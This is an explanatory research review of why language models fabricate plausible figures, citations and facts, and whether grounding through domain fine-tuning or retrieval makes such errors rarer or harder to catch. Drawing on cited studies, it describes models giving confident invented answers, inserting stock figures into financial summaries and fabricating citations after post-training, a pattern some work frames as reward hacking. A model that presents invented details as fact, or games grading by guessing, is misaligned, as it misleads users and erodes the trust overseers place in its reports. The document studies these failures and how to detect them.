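# Plausible fabrications: does grounding language models in real data make their errors rarer or harder to catch?

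## What does it mean for a fabrication to fit its context?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write by predicting the next piece of text. Sometimes they state things that have no source, such as a sales figure that no company reported or a court ruling that no judge wrote. One common remedy is to tie the model to real material, either by training it further on texts from a field or by giving it documents to answer from. Models still invent things after this, and the inventions can closely resemble the real material. The remedy might therefore make errors rarer, harder to catch, or both.

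Suppose a company had revenue of USD 2.9 billion last year, and a model asked to summarise its results puts the figure at USD 330 trillion. Almost anyone would catch that, since the whole world economy produces less in a year. If the model writes USD 3.3 billion instead, the figure is equally invented but only about 14% too high. Most readers would miss the error, including many who know a lot about finance, because USD 3.3 billion is an ordinary revenue for a company of this size. An analyst who follows the company closely might remember the true number, but everyone else would have to check the annual report.

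A reader who rejects 330 trillion as absurd has run a *plausibility check*, judging the claim by how well it fits what they already know, without consulting a source. A *source check* compares the claim with the document or record it should come from, such as the annual report. People seem to rely heavily on plausibility. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study of users, 68% of participants reported personal experience of false model output, and 58% of that group said they recognised it mainly by poor content quality. Another 5% mentioned intuition or common sense. People can only report the errors they noticed, so the survey can't show how many figures like 3.3 billion they missed.

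I took the figure of 3.3 billion from *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*. Li and Liu (2026) found that their finance-trained models inserted "USD 3.3 billion", one of the models' stock figures, into summaries of unrelated texts.

A *fabrication* here is a specific claim, figure, quotation or reference that a model produces without a basis in any source and presents as fact. A *context-calibrated* fabrication is one whose details fit the range, format and vocabulary of the real material in the model's training data or input. The phrase is descriptive and has no settled definition in the literature. It is unrelated to statistical calibration, in which a forecaster's 70% predictions come true 70% of the time. Fit comes in degrees. The figure 330 trillion has the right format but the wrong range, while 3.3 billion is also false but fits both.

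*Hallucination* is a more familiar word than *fabrication*, but researchers apply it to almost any false or unsupported output. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed the papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025 and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. This report uses the word only when describing studies that use it.

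### Two ways to ground a model

*Grounding* means tying a model to real material. One way to do this is *domain fine-tuning*, which means training a general model further on texts from a single field. Li and Liu fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, on about 1,000 examples derived from public financial texts such as earnings summaries. This kind of training adjusts the model's parameters so that it is more likely to use the field's phrasing and formats. But when the model later writes about a company, it can consult a report only if someone includes one in its input.

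The other way is to put documents in the input. *Retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG) automates this. A search system fetches documents relevant to the question, and the model answers using both. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a test of commercial legal research tools, compares this to an open-book exam. If a model without documents is asked when the US Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*, it has to rely on what it retained from training. For a more obscure case, it may give a realistic-sounding year that is wrong. With retrieval, the system looks the case up first.

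Retrieval can also help readers catch errors, because a RAG answer often comes with its source documents, and checking them may be quick. A fine-tuned model's answer comes with no such documents. Grounding a model through retrieval could therefore make its errors easier to catch, provided that readers use the documents.

### Supported is not the same as true

When a model is given documents, its claims can be right or wrong in two ways. A claim is *faithful* if the documents support it, and *factual* if it is true, whatever the documents say. Suppose a company's annual report gives revenue as 2.9 billion and the auditors later correct this to 2.7 billion. A summary that repeats 2.9 billion from the old report is faithful but not factual. If the model correctly adds the company's founding year from memory, that claim is factual but not faithful.

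Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, build a detection method on this distinction. They split the probability that a claim is true into two branches:

P(true) = P(faithful) × P(true | faithful) + P(unfaithful) × P(true | unfaithful)

The vertical bar means "given that". As a made-up example, if 90% of a model's claims are faithful and 95% of those are true, while only half of the unfaithful claims are true, then 90.5% of all claims are true. Faithful claims account for 4.5 of the 9.5 percentage points that are false, so nearly half of the errors would pass a check against the retrieved documents. A faithful claim can be false because the documents are wrong or because, as Fadeeva and colleagues point out, the model picks a name that occurs in the documents but doesn't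 answer the question.

Researchers often measure faithfulness and factuality with the same procedure and change only the evidence. *Listen to the Context* (2025), a study of answers to climate questions, calculates the percentage of claims in an answer that the evidence supports. It uses the passages that the system retrieved to score faithfulness, and evidence from a wider knowledge base to score factuality. Factuality scores like this one are limited by the quality of the knowledge base.

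A *misgrounded* claim is one that the model attaches to a real source that does not support it. Magesh and colleagues give the example of a true statement, that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. The statement is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that established the right, misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, and ungrounded if it cites nothing. They count the misgrounded version as a hallucination but the ungrounded version as only incomplete, since it makes no false assertion about a source. They also argue that misleading citations to real cases may be more dangerous than invented cases. Such a citation leads to a genuine document, so a lawyer has to read the case and compare it with the claim to find the problem.

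Magesh and colleagues call an answer grounded only if it rests on the law that governs the question, whereas computer scientists usually call an answer grounded if it sticks to the supplied documents, even irrelevant ones. Below, "grounding" refers to what engineers do to a model, whether or not that succeeds.

### What researchers mean by "confabulation"

Psychiatrists use "confabulation" for false accounts that patients produce to fill gaps in memory, with no intent to deceive. AI researchers borrowed the word and gave it conflicting definitions.

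In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) reserve the term "confabulation" for claims that are "both wrong and arbitrary", meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts the model's random choice of words. In their example, a model was asked the same question about what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, and it sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Their method samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how widely the meanings vary. They set aside errors that a model makes consistently, for example because its training data contained a common misconception, and Farquhar said in the University of Oxford's announcement (2024) that the method won't catch them.

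Kim and colleagues come close to reversing this. They take a question that the model got wrong and ask it again with other phrasings, instructions and sampling settings, none of which adds information. If any variant produces the right answer, they call the error a *semantic illusion*, after an old puzzle in which people are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark and answer "two", though they know the ark was Noah's. If no variant produces the right answer and the model never expresses doubt, they call the error a *confabulation*, which existing methods struggle to correct.

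Under this second test, the sotorasib error is a semantic illusion rather than a confabulation, because another sample recovers the right answer. A model that answered KRAS G12D however it was asked would be confabulating by Kim and colleagues' definition but not by Farquhar and colleagues'. The two definitions overlap when the answers vary and are all wrong. Yarin Gal of Oxford co-authored both papers, so the research groups' unfamiliarity with each other's work can't explain the conflict.

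*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) offers a geometric definition based on embeddings, which represent texts as points in a space where texts with similar wording and topic lie close together. Around each question, Marín defines a region of plausible answers that share vocabulary, names and sentence structure with correct answers. A confabulation lies outside this region. He calls an error inside it, such as naming Sydney as the capital of Australia, a "factual error within frame", and this category matches context-calibrated fabrication. One of his own examples blurs the boundary. A person with no expert knowledge explained the rules of a Roth IRA, an American retirement account, and invented a flat 15% withdrawal tax and compulsory payouts at 65. Marín classifies the answer as a confabulation, but also observes that its vocabulary is so thoroughly financial that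 it lies right next to the correct answer.

*ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of scientific errors, comes closest to the sense of "fitting its context" that matters here. It describes false scientific text that is fluent, plausible and contextually appropriate, such as the statement that mitochondria produce glucose through cellular respiration.

Below, "confabulation" means context-calibrated fabrication, except in descriptions of particular studies. The fabrication must fit the real material, but the model need not repeat it when asked again. Asking twice exposes the error if the model gives revenue as 3.3 billion and then 3.1 billion, but makes the figure look more reliable if the model repeats 3.3 billion.

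### How many errors survive

What a user of the finished text cares about is the number of errors still in it after somebody has checked it. That number depends on two quantities:

surviving errors = e × (1 − d)

Here e is the number of errors the model makes, say per 100 claims. If e counts only fabrications, then e per 100 claims is the *fabrication rate*. The *detectability* of the errors, d, is the probability that the checker catches any one of them. It depends on the checker and on the time and tools available. The same false revenue figure may have a d near zero for a hurried reader and near one for an auditor with access to the accounts.

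Li and Liu use "detectability" differently, sorting fabrications by the kind of check that could find them. A simple pattern search can find currency amounts, other numbers have to be compared with the source text, and vague claims such as "maintained stable debt levels" have to be understood. They class an invented "USD 1.3 billion" as *overt* because a script can pick out any currency amount, even though a human reader may find nothing odd about it.

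Suppose an ungrounded model makes 20 errors per 100 claims and a checker catches 80% of them, so 4 survive. If grounding cuts the errors to 6 but the checker catches only 30% of those, 4.2 survive, and the checked text is slightly worse than before. Grounding reduces the surviving errors only if it cuts the error rate by a larger factor than it raises the share of errors the checker misses. Here, errors fell by a factor of 3.3, but the share missed rose from 20% to 70%, a factor of 3.5. If grounding had cut the errors to 5, only 3.5 would have survived.

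### Three ways for detection to fall

A drop in d can be harmless. Grounding could lower d in three ways, with very different results.

The harmless explanation for a lower detection rate is that grounding removes the easy errors and leaves the hard ones. Say an ungrounded model makes 10 obvious errors, of which a checker catches 90%, and 5 subtle ones, of which it catches 20%. The checker finds 10 of the 15, or 67%, and 5 survive. The grounded model makes 1 obvious error and 4 subtle ones. The same checker now finds 34% of them, and 3.3 survive on average. The detection rate has roughly halved, but no error became harder to catch, and the reader is better off because fewer errors survive. As long as grounding only removes errors, the number that survive can't go up.

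Grounding could also move individual errors closer to the truth. After training on financial reports, a model that would have written the revenue as 330 trillion might write 3.3 billion, which is still wrong. Suppose the model still makes 15 errors, but 7 of the 10 obvious ones have become subtle. The checker again finds 34% of the errors, and this time it misses 9.9.

In the third way, the errors stay the same, but people may check less when the text looks professional or carries citations. If this halves the chance of catching each error, to 45% for obvious errors and 10% for subtle ones, 10 of the original 15 errors go uncaught.

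| Situation | Errors made | Share caught | Errors surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded model | 15 | 67% | 5.0 |
| Grounding removes mostly easy errors | 5 | 34% | 3.3 |
| Grounding moves errors closer to the truth | 15 | 34% | 9.9 |
| Readers check half as well | 15 | 33% | 10.0 |

These numbers are invented, and real grounding probably has a mix of the effects shown. Still, if a study reported only that detection fell from two thirds to one third, its result would fit all three of the lower rows. Grounding helped in one of those rows and doubled the damage in the other two.

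### Sensitivity and criterion

The measure d is ambiguous in a second way. A checker that declares every claim false would catch 100% of fabrications but be useless. Judging a checker also requires knowing how often it rejects true claims.

Signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, handles this by separating *sensitivity*, how well the checker can tell true claims from false ones, from *criterion*, how readily the checker calls something false. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the framework to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs of AI systems, a situation very close to this one.

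Let H be the hit rate, the share of fabrications that the checker calls false. This is the same quantity as d above. Let FA be the false-alarm rate, the share of true claims that the checker wrongly calls false. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is then

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. A d′ of zero means that the checker flags true and false claims equally often. (Despite the notation, d and d′ are different things: d is a probability and d′ can exceed 1.) The criterion is c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)], and a positive c means that the checker is reluctant to call things false.

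Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, showed people a display while another task kept them busy, then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual. When there was an unexpected object, 71% said yes, compared with about 7% when there was none. These rates give a d′ of about 2.0 and a c of 0.45, so as a group the observers could distinguish the two situations quite well but leaned towards denying that they had seen anything.

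Suppose a checker catches 80% of fabrications and wrongly flags 10% of true claims, which gives a d′ of 2.1. After grounding, the checker catches only 30% of fabrications. If the checker now flags just 0.4% of true claims, d′ is still 2.1 and the checker has only become more trusting, which a warning might fix. If the checker still flags 10% of true claims, d′ has dropped to about 0.8. A warning would then mostly produce more false alarms, and the checker needs a better way to tell true claims from false ones, such as access to the source documents.

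Research on fake news shows how easily people confuse a better ability to tell true from false with a greater readiness to call everything false. (These studies usually reverse the convention and treat true news as the signal, so a hit is a true headline that the reader accepts.) In the online game Bad News, players learn the tricks of misinformation by spreading it themselves, and early evaluations found that they rated fake headlines as less reliable afterwards. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, report that a later reanalysis of those data found that in all but two cases players had become more sceptical of all news and no better at telling true from false. When they retested one of the two exceptions with 150 Indian participants and a better-balanced design, the improvement in discrimination disappeared. Conversely, in *Time pressure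 reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, hurried participants got worse at telling true news from false, but their general readiness to call news false did not change.

Even a fall in d′ doesn't show that grounding has made individual errors harder to catch, because d′ can also fall when grounding removes mostly easy errors. In the earlier example where this happened, the hit rate fell from 67% to 34%. If the checker wrongly flags 10% of true claims both before and after grounding, d′ falls from about 1.7 to 0.9, although the checker is just as skilled and every remaining error is just as easy to catch as before. To distinguish between these explanations, a study has to compare errors of the same kind before and after grounding.

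## Why do models invent details that look real?

### Filling a gap with a typical value

A language model writes one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to assign a probability to every token that could come next, picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. It does not look up facts during this process. If the training texts repeated a fact often enough, the right token gets nearly all the probability, as "Paris" does after "The capital of France is". If they didn't, the probability spreads over tokens that usually appear in similar contexts, and the model still picks one.

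A model completing the sentence "Last year the retailer's revenue grew by" may never have seen the real figure, but it was trained on thousands of similar sentences, most of which continue with a smallish number and a percent sign. So it writes a figure such as 7%. It then predicts every later token from text that includes this figure, which makes it more likely to mention strong online sales than a collapse in demand. As a result, the invented figure and the text around it end up agreeing with each other.

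Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday in day-month format, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. These are all valid dates, but his birthday is in autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of his dissertation. One answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" and another "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games". Both titles are wrong but plausible, since Kalai works on the theory of machine learning.

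Knowing who Kalai is makes his dissertation title much easier to guess but doesn't help with his birthday, and the models' answers reflected that difference. The more a model has learned about the context of a missing fact, the more closely its invention will resemble the real one.

### When a plausibility check is worthless

Suppose a checker reads a figure x in a context c, where c includes everything the checker already knows about the company, the industry and the rest of the text. Let f(x | c) be how often true figures in such contexts take the value x, and g(x | c) how often fabricated figures do. A plausibility check has only one thing to work with, the *likelihood ratio*:

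LR(x) = g(x | c) / f(x | c)

By Bayes' rule, reading the figure multiplies the odds that it is fabricated by this ratio. If 5% of the figures in such texts are fabricated and this one is ten times as common among fabrications as among true figures, the probability that it is fabricated rises from 5% to about 34%. If the ratio is 1, reading the figure leaves the probability at 5%.

If true and fabricated figures have the same distribution, the ratio between the two distributions is 1 everywhere. Any rule the checker uses will then flag the same share of true figures as of fabricated ones, so d′ is zero. Neither a warning nor more care will change this. Checking the source does help, because the annual report adds information that rules out every value but one.

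This follows from elementary probability, but whether real fabrications ever come close to the distribution of true values is an empirical question.

To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose that true growth rates in some industry follow a normal distribution with a mean of 8% and a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and that a reader flags anything above 16%. The reader would wrongly flag 2.3% of the true rates. The table shows what would happen to 20 fabrications from models that have learned more or less about the industry.

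| Mean and standard deviation of fabricated rates | Fabrications flagged | True rates flagged | Fabrications surviving, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 15 points | 73% | 2.3% | 5.5 |
| 10%, 5 points | 12% | 2.3% | 17.7 |
| 8%, 4 points (same as the truth) | 2.3% | 2.3% | 19.5 |
| 8%, 1 point | almost 0% | 2.3% | 20.0 |

Being stricter wouldn't help the reader in the third row, because flagging everything above 12% would catch 16% of the fabrications but also flag 16% of the true rates. The well-informed model would have to make fewer than 6 fabrications, instead of 20, to leave this reader no worse off than the poorly informed model did.

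A plausible fabrication needn't be close to the truth about a particular company. When the fabricated growth rates have the same distribution as the true ones, they still miss the correct rate by about 4.5 points on average, which is more than half the typical growth rate. That is much better than the poorly informed model's average miss of about 19 points, and it might be good enough for someone who only wants a rough idea. A count of surviving errors doesn't reflect this benefit.

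In the last row, the model's figures stay close to the average, but real companies sometimes grow by 20%. This reader would therefore flag only true figures.

### Where the two distributions come apart

Real models don't satisfy the condition exactly, and each departure from it gives a checker something to work with.

Invented details can differ from real ones in how often they repeat. A model that always picks the most probable token, instead of sampling, will tend to give the same typical value again and again. Li and Liu's finance-trained models, which kept giving the figure USD 3.3 billion, behaved somewhat like this. A growth rate of 8% is too ordinary to raise suspicion in a single summary, but someone with a hundred summaries might notice that forty of them give the same rate.

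Figures that are plausible individually can also be inconsistent with each other. In "Revenue rose 8% to USD 3.3 billion, from USD 2.5 billion", each number is unremarkable, but the rise from 2.5 to 3.3 is 32%. A reader can catch this error by doing the arithmetic, without opening a source. The argument holds in full only if the model matches the joint distribution of everything in the sentence, which is much harder than matching each number separately.

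A checker may also know things the model doesn't. Suppose an analyst knows that this particular company grows by about 4% a year, give or take 1 point, and flags anything outside 2% to 6%. That rule wrongly flags about 5% of true rates but catches 76% of the fabrications from the third row of the table, which the ordinary reader had no hope of catching. Plausibility therefore always depends on who is checking. The check works because the checker knows more than the model, and grounding narrows that gap whenever it gives the model information the checker already had.

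Finally, a reader can be more suspicious of claims about obscure subjects before even looking at the claims. *PhantomBench* (2026), a benchmark that asks models about nonexistent concepts, cites as well established the finding that models are more likely to fabricate information about a concept the rarer it is in the training data. In the Bayesian calculation, an obscure subject raises the starting odds of fabrication but doesn't change the likelihood ratio.

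### Familiar names and missing facts

Developers can train a chatbot to answer "I don't know" instead of inventing a detail. This often fails, and research on the internal workings of models suggests one reason is that a familiar name can trigger the mechanism that permits an answer, even when the model lacks the particular fact.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied Google's small Gemma 2 models with *sparse autoencoders*, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features that people can often interpret. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Some features were active almost only for known entities and others almost only for unknown ones. The main "unknown" feature responded to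 "Michael Joordan" and the film "20 Angry Men", while the main "known" feature responded to Michael Jordan and "12 Angry Men".

To test whether these features affect the model's answers, the researchers changed them artificially and put 100 questions about unknown entities to the chat version of the smallest model. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model refuse almost every time, and could even make it refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the "unknown" feature's influence from the model's weights sharply reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, although in one example it led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The evidence is stronger for a feature that triggers refusal than for one that triggers invention. The patterns were similar but weaker in a larger Gemma model and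 in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

These features affect recall as well as refusal. Components called attention heads normally carry facts about an entity from its name to the place where the answer begins. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" feature, these heads attended less to the name, even when the model could normally recall facts about the entity.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, appears to work in a related way, refusing by default. Features associated with being unable to answer become active for almost any question, and features for familiar names suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replies that it can't find such a person. Artificially strengthening the familiarity features makes it name a seemingly random sport instead.

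The same model also makes this mistake without any interference. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous deep learning paper that Karpathy didn't write. When asked the same about a lesser-known researcher, it replied that it couldn't name a paper with confidence. Some of the familiarity features were active in the Karpathy case, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. These interventions have to be far stronger than the features' natural activity, so the features probably explain only part of the mistake.

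If this account is right, models tend to fail to refuse where they have absorbed plenty of related material, which is also where their inventions should be most plausible. Training a model on a field's texts could make this worse by making company names familiar without fixing each company's figures in memory. Neither set of experiments measured how plausible the inventions were, so this remains a guess, but some behavioural evidence supports the idea that models refuse less often when they have absorbed related material. *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of longer conversations, found that models abstained more often when a question concerned a wholly made-up artwork or research paper than when it concerned a real but niche one. The paper suggests that niche items leave some traces in the training data, while made-up ones usually leave none.

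Familiarity doesn't fully explain invented details, because a model can have an internal warning signal, invisible to readers of its text, and answer anyway. The forum post *Abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* reports that in Llama 3.1 8B, the internal signal for whether a question has an answer is separate from the model's tendency to abstain. Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature in an earlier Gemma chat model that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones. Given one wrong and one right answer, the feature would be more active before the wrong one about 73% of the time.

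Models can also make plausible errors about things they know. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gave models descriptions that could fit either of two similar scientists, followed by a fact that ruled one of them out. For example, a model might be asked whether Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein is the physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity. It may still pick Einstein, because the training texts link him so strongly to relativity. Across 2,925 questions, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37%, depending on the model and its reasoning settings. Many of the errors occurred even though the model gave correct answers when asked about the relevant facts separately. Errors like these look plausible because they follow a common association, and supplying the model with more facts may do little to prevent them.

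### Why training leaves the guessing in place

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) explain the guessing statistically in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, building on a 2024 result by Kalai and Santosh Vempala. One part of their explanation covers *pretraining*, the initial training on large amounts of text, and the other covers how developers grade models afterwards.

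For the pretraining part, imagine a test made up half of valid statements and half of random plausible errors, where the task is to say which is which. Any language model can take this test: count a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration, which pretraining tends to make small. Spelling has patterns, so a model can learn to sort right from wrong and rarely misspells. Birthdays have none. Each person has 364 wrong dates for every right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny, and a model that never saw the date can't sort the statements. Such a model will make errors even if its training data contained none.

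From this they derive a more concrete bound. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the share of things not yet seen from the share seen only once. The bound is approximate because it includes a correction that lowers it, though by less as the amount of data grows. Assuming perfect calibration, their formula gives a guaranteed minimum error rate of under 8% with a million training examples and about 19% with a billion.

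The bound doesn't cover everything models are known for inventing. Publications are mentioned many times, on personal pages, in CVs and in other papers' reference lists, so few should appear only once in the training data. Yet models still fabricate references. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a neural network is worse at storing titles than a database.

The second part of the account is that grading usually rewards guessing. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and none for anything else, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Of ten popular benchmarks reviewed in the paper, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and the tenth gave only partial credit. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini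 got more than three quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

They propose stating the penalty in the question. If a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure, a wrong answer should lose three points, so that guessing with less confidence lowers the score on average. To test the idea, they had four leading models from 2025 generate two answers and abstain if the answers disagreed. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, this fix lowered every model's score. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, fell from 0.71 to 0.61. When the question included a scoring rule equivalent to losing one point per error, the same fix raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55, and the other three models improved too. With penalties of three or nine points and no fix, all four models scored worse than if they had never answered, so stating the penalty evidently doesn't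 cure overconfidence.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects to the idea of rewarded guessing, arguing that a model never chooses between answering and abstaining because it can only generate text. But "I don't know" is also text, and developers can make it more or less likely. Ferrando and colleagues made refusals more or less frequent by changing a single feature. When asked about people they didn't recognise, some of the models in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) often refused, while others always produced a confident biography. The objection is stronger for models that have only been pretrained, since they haven't yet been trained to decline.

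Researchers also dispute whether fabrication is inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. Kalai and colleagues offer a counterexample, a system that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, does simple sums and responds "I don't know" to everything else. The two groups seem to disagree mostly about definitions. Xu and colleagues count any mismatch with the correct answer as a hallucination, while Kalai and colleagues treat abstaining as valid.

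Whether rewards during training cause the guessing is harder to establish. The SimpleQA experiment shows that accuracy scores discourage a fix, but not that they caused the problem. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) comes closer to showing this by comparing models before and after *post-training*, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The study put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to twelve versions of openly available models. Citation fabrication rose from 4.8% in the pretrained versions to 56.7% in the post-trained ones. Explicitly asking for citations increased fabrication in the post-trained versions but not in the pretrained ones, and asking for answers of similar length without citations had a smaller effect.

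That looks like good evidence for the incentive account, but a more specific prediction failed. Before collecting any data, Naboulsi reasoned that if reward drives fabrication, post-training should increase it most where the incentive to fabricate is strongest, but it didn't. Instruction-following could explain the other results, since a model trained to follow instructions will supply citations when someone asks for them. Settling the matter would take an experiment that changes the reward during training. Kalai and colleagues also point out that post-training reduces some other errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

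### Rate and detectability

Kalai and colleagues proved theorems that set a lower bound on the error rate of pretrained models, and Naboulsi measured how often models fabricate citations. Neither result shows how easily a reader would catch the errors. The theorems assume that errors are plausible, because they define an error as an invalid text within a set of plausible ones.

If nothing in the training data separates a person's true birthday from the 364 false ones, a reader who knows only what is in that data can't separate them either. This is the likelihood-ratio argument applied to a reader with no more information than the model. Extending it to actual readers is an inference, because most of them know some things that aren't in the data and don't know a great deal that is.

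The evidence is mixed on whether models' errors carry visible warning signs. Kim and colleagues argue that as models learn to express uncertainty, the errors left over are mostly confident ones, which give the reader no cue to check. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for computer code. It gave 17 models programming requests they should have refused, such as ones involving plausible but nonexistent entities. The two oldest models hedged in only 4% of their faulty responses, compared with 29% for the three models that failed least often, though the trend across all 17 could be chance (p = 0.06). Part of the difference arises because Kim and colleagues wouldn't count a hedged answer as a hallucination. But a hedge still makes an error easier for a reader to catch, even when the invented detail looks entirely real.

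Naboulsi's study also used a scoring model that was given only surface features of citations, not whether the cited works existed. It rated the post-trained output higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations. A person who counts references without opening them might do the same, but the study didn't test people.

To show that grounding makes fabrications harder to catch, researchers would have to compare invented values with true ones from the same contexts, before and after grounding. If invented growth rates moved from the first row of the table to the third, a plausibility check would become nearly useless. If they instead clustered on a few numbers, counting values across many documents could expose them.

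## What does training on domain text do to fabrication?

The most direct evidence comes from finance. Li and Liu trained two finance versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a 2023 model. They trained the language version on about 1,000 writing tasks, such as summarising earnings reports and listing risks. For the arithmetic version, they added 500 questions about financial concepts and 2,000 calculations. The original model and both finance versions then summarised the same 240 passages, of which 160 were synthetic and 80 came from real 10-K filings, the annual reports that US companies must publish. Half of the passages contained absolute figures, such as revenue in dollars, and the rest contained none, though some gave percentages.

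A program checked each summary against its passage for Li and Liu's three kinds of fabrication. From easiest to hardest for software to detect, these are currency amounts, bare quantities such as "3.3 billion", and trends or conditions without a number.

| Summaries flagged for | Original model | Language version | Arithmetic version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented currency amounts | 5.4% | 82.5% | 90.8% |
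| Invented bare quantities | 3.3% | 34.6% | 45.8% |
| Unsupported trends or conditions | 17.9% | 3.8% | 13.3% |

Some of these numbers are unreliable. The paper's abstract gives 98% for the arithmetic version, but the tables give 90.8%. The program also sometimes counted an amount as invented when the original model had correctly copied it from a real filing, and these false alarms account for nearly all of the 5.4%. Most of the 17.9% are false alarms too, triggered by phrases such as "remained stable" that came from the passage.

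The 120 passages without absolute figures allow a cleaner comparison, because any currency amount in their summaries must be invented. The original model invented an amount in 1 of these 120 summaries, the language version in 116 and the arithmetic version in 108.

The original model made almost no fabrications, so the training added fabrications rather than only disguising ones the model would have made anyway. Even a reader who caught every invented amount in the finance versions' summaries would be no better off than with the original model's.

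Weak arithmetic doesn't explain the result. Another version, trained only on calculations, came within 1% of the right answer on 16 of 50 test problems, while the original model never did. On a five-point automatic quality scale, the language training improved the model's lists of key points from 3.8 to 4.9 but lowered its summaries from 4.7 to 1.6. Li and Liu suggest that the model learned what a financial summary usually contains and now includes those parts whether or not they are in the passage.

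Li and Liu also conclude that arithmetic training makes fabrication worse, but the evidence is much weaker. To check whether the larger amount of training data was responsible, they trained a control model on 3,500 language examples, and it invented currency amounts in 64.6% of summaries. However, the control model often repeated one sentence until it ran out of space, which left less room for inventions. Li and Liu accept that this makes 64.6% too low, but say that it doesn't affect the 26-point gap between the control and the arithmetic version. That can't be right, because a control rate that is too low makes the gap too large.

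Comparing the two finance versions directly doesn't settle it either. The arithmetic version's higher rate comes entirely from synthetic passages with figures, where flagged summaries rose from 47 to 76 out of 80. On the real filings, they fell from 72 to 62 out of 80.

### The same figure in half of the summaries

Li and Liu call the main pattern behind these fabrications *template injection*, in which the model inserts a memorised value regardless of what the passage contains. The language version included "USD 3.3 billion" in 37% of its summaries, and the arithmetic version included "USD 1011 million" in half of its summaries, usually as operating cash flow. Neither figure appeared in any of the original model's summaries.

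In one example, the passage reported that Nvidia's data centre revenue had grown by 142% and gave no dollar amounts. The original model repeated the 142%. The language version reported company revenue of USD 1.3 billion, growth of 13% and a decline in operating income. Nvidia's actual revenue that year was about USD 130 billion. The invented figures would suit a typical company's financial report, but anyone who follows Nvidia would reject them.

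A reader who sees one such summary of a less famous company has little reason to doubt it, but a reader who sees several can notice the same invented figure recurring. If half of all summaries contain the same cash-flow figure, a reader of six summaries of unrelated companies has about an 89% chance of seeing it at least twice. Li and Liu had the models always pick the most probable token, and random sampling would probably make the repetition harder to spot.

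Their ranking by detectability applies to programs, not to people. In a sample that two annotators checked against the passages, the program missed 1 of 88 invented currency amounts but 34 of 73 invented bare quantities. The second row of the table therefore understates the number of invented bare quantities. It also overlaps with the first row, because the program could count "USD 3.3 billion" under both headings.

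### When the training examples contain unsupported facts

Li and Liu generated their training examples synthetically from public financial texts, and they do not establish where the stock values came from. The cause may be that some of the example summaries contained figures that were not in the passages they summarised. A model trained on such examples learns to add figures of its own.

Something similar happens in medicine. Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, studied the summaries that doctors write for patients leaving hospital. Doctors often include things they know from elsewhere. This is normal practice, but it makes the summaries poor training data because they contain facts missing from the notes a model would receive.

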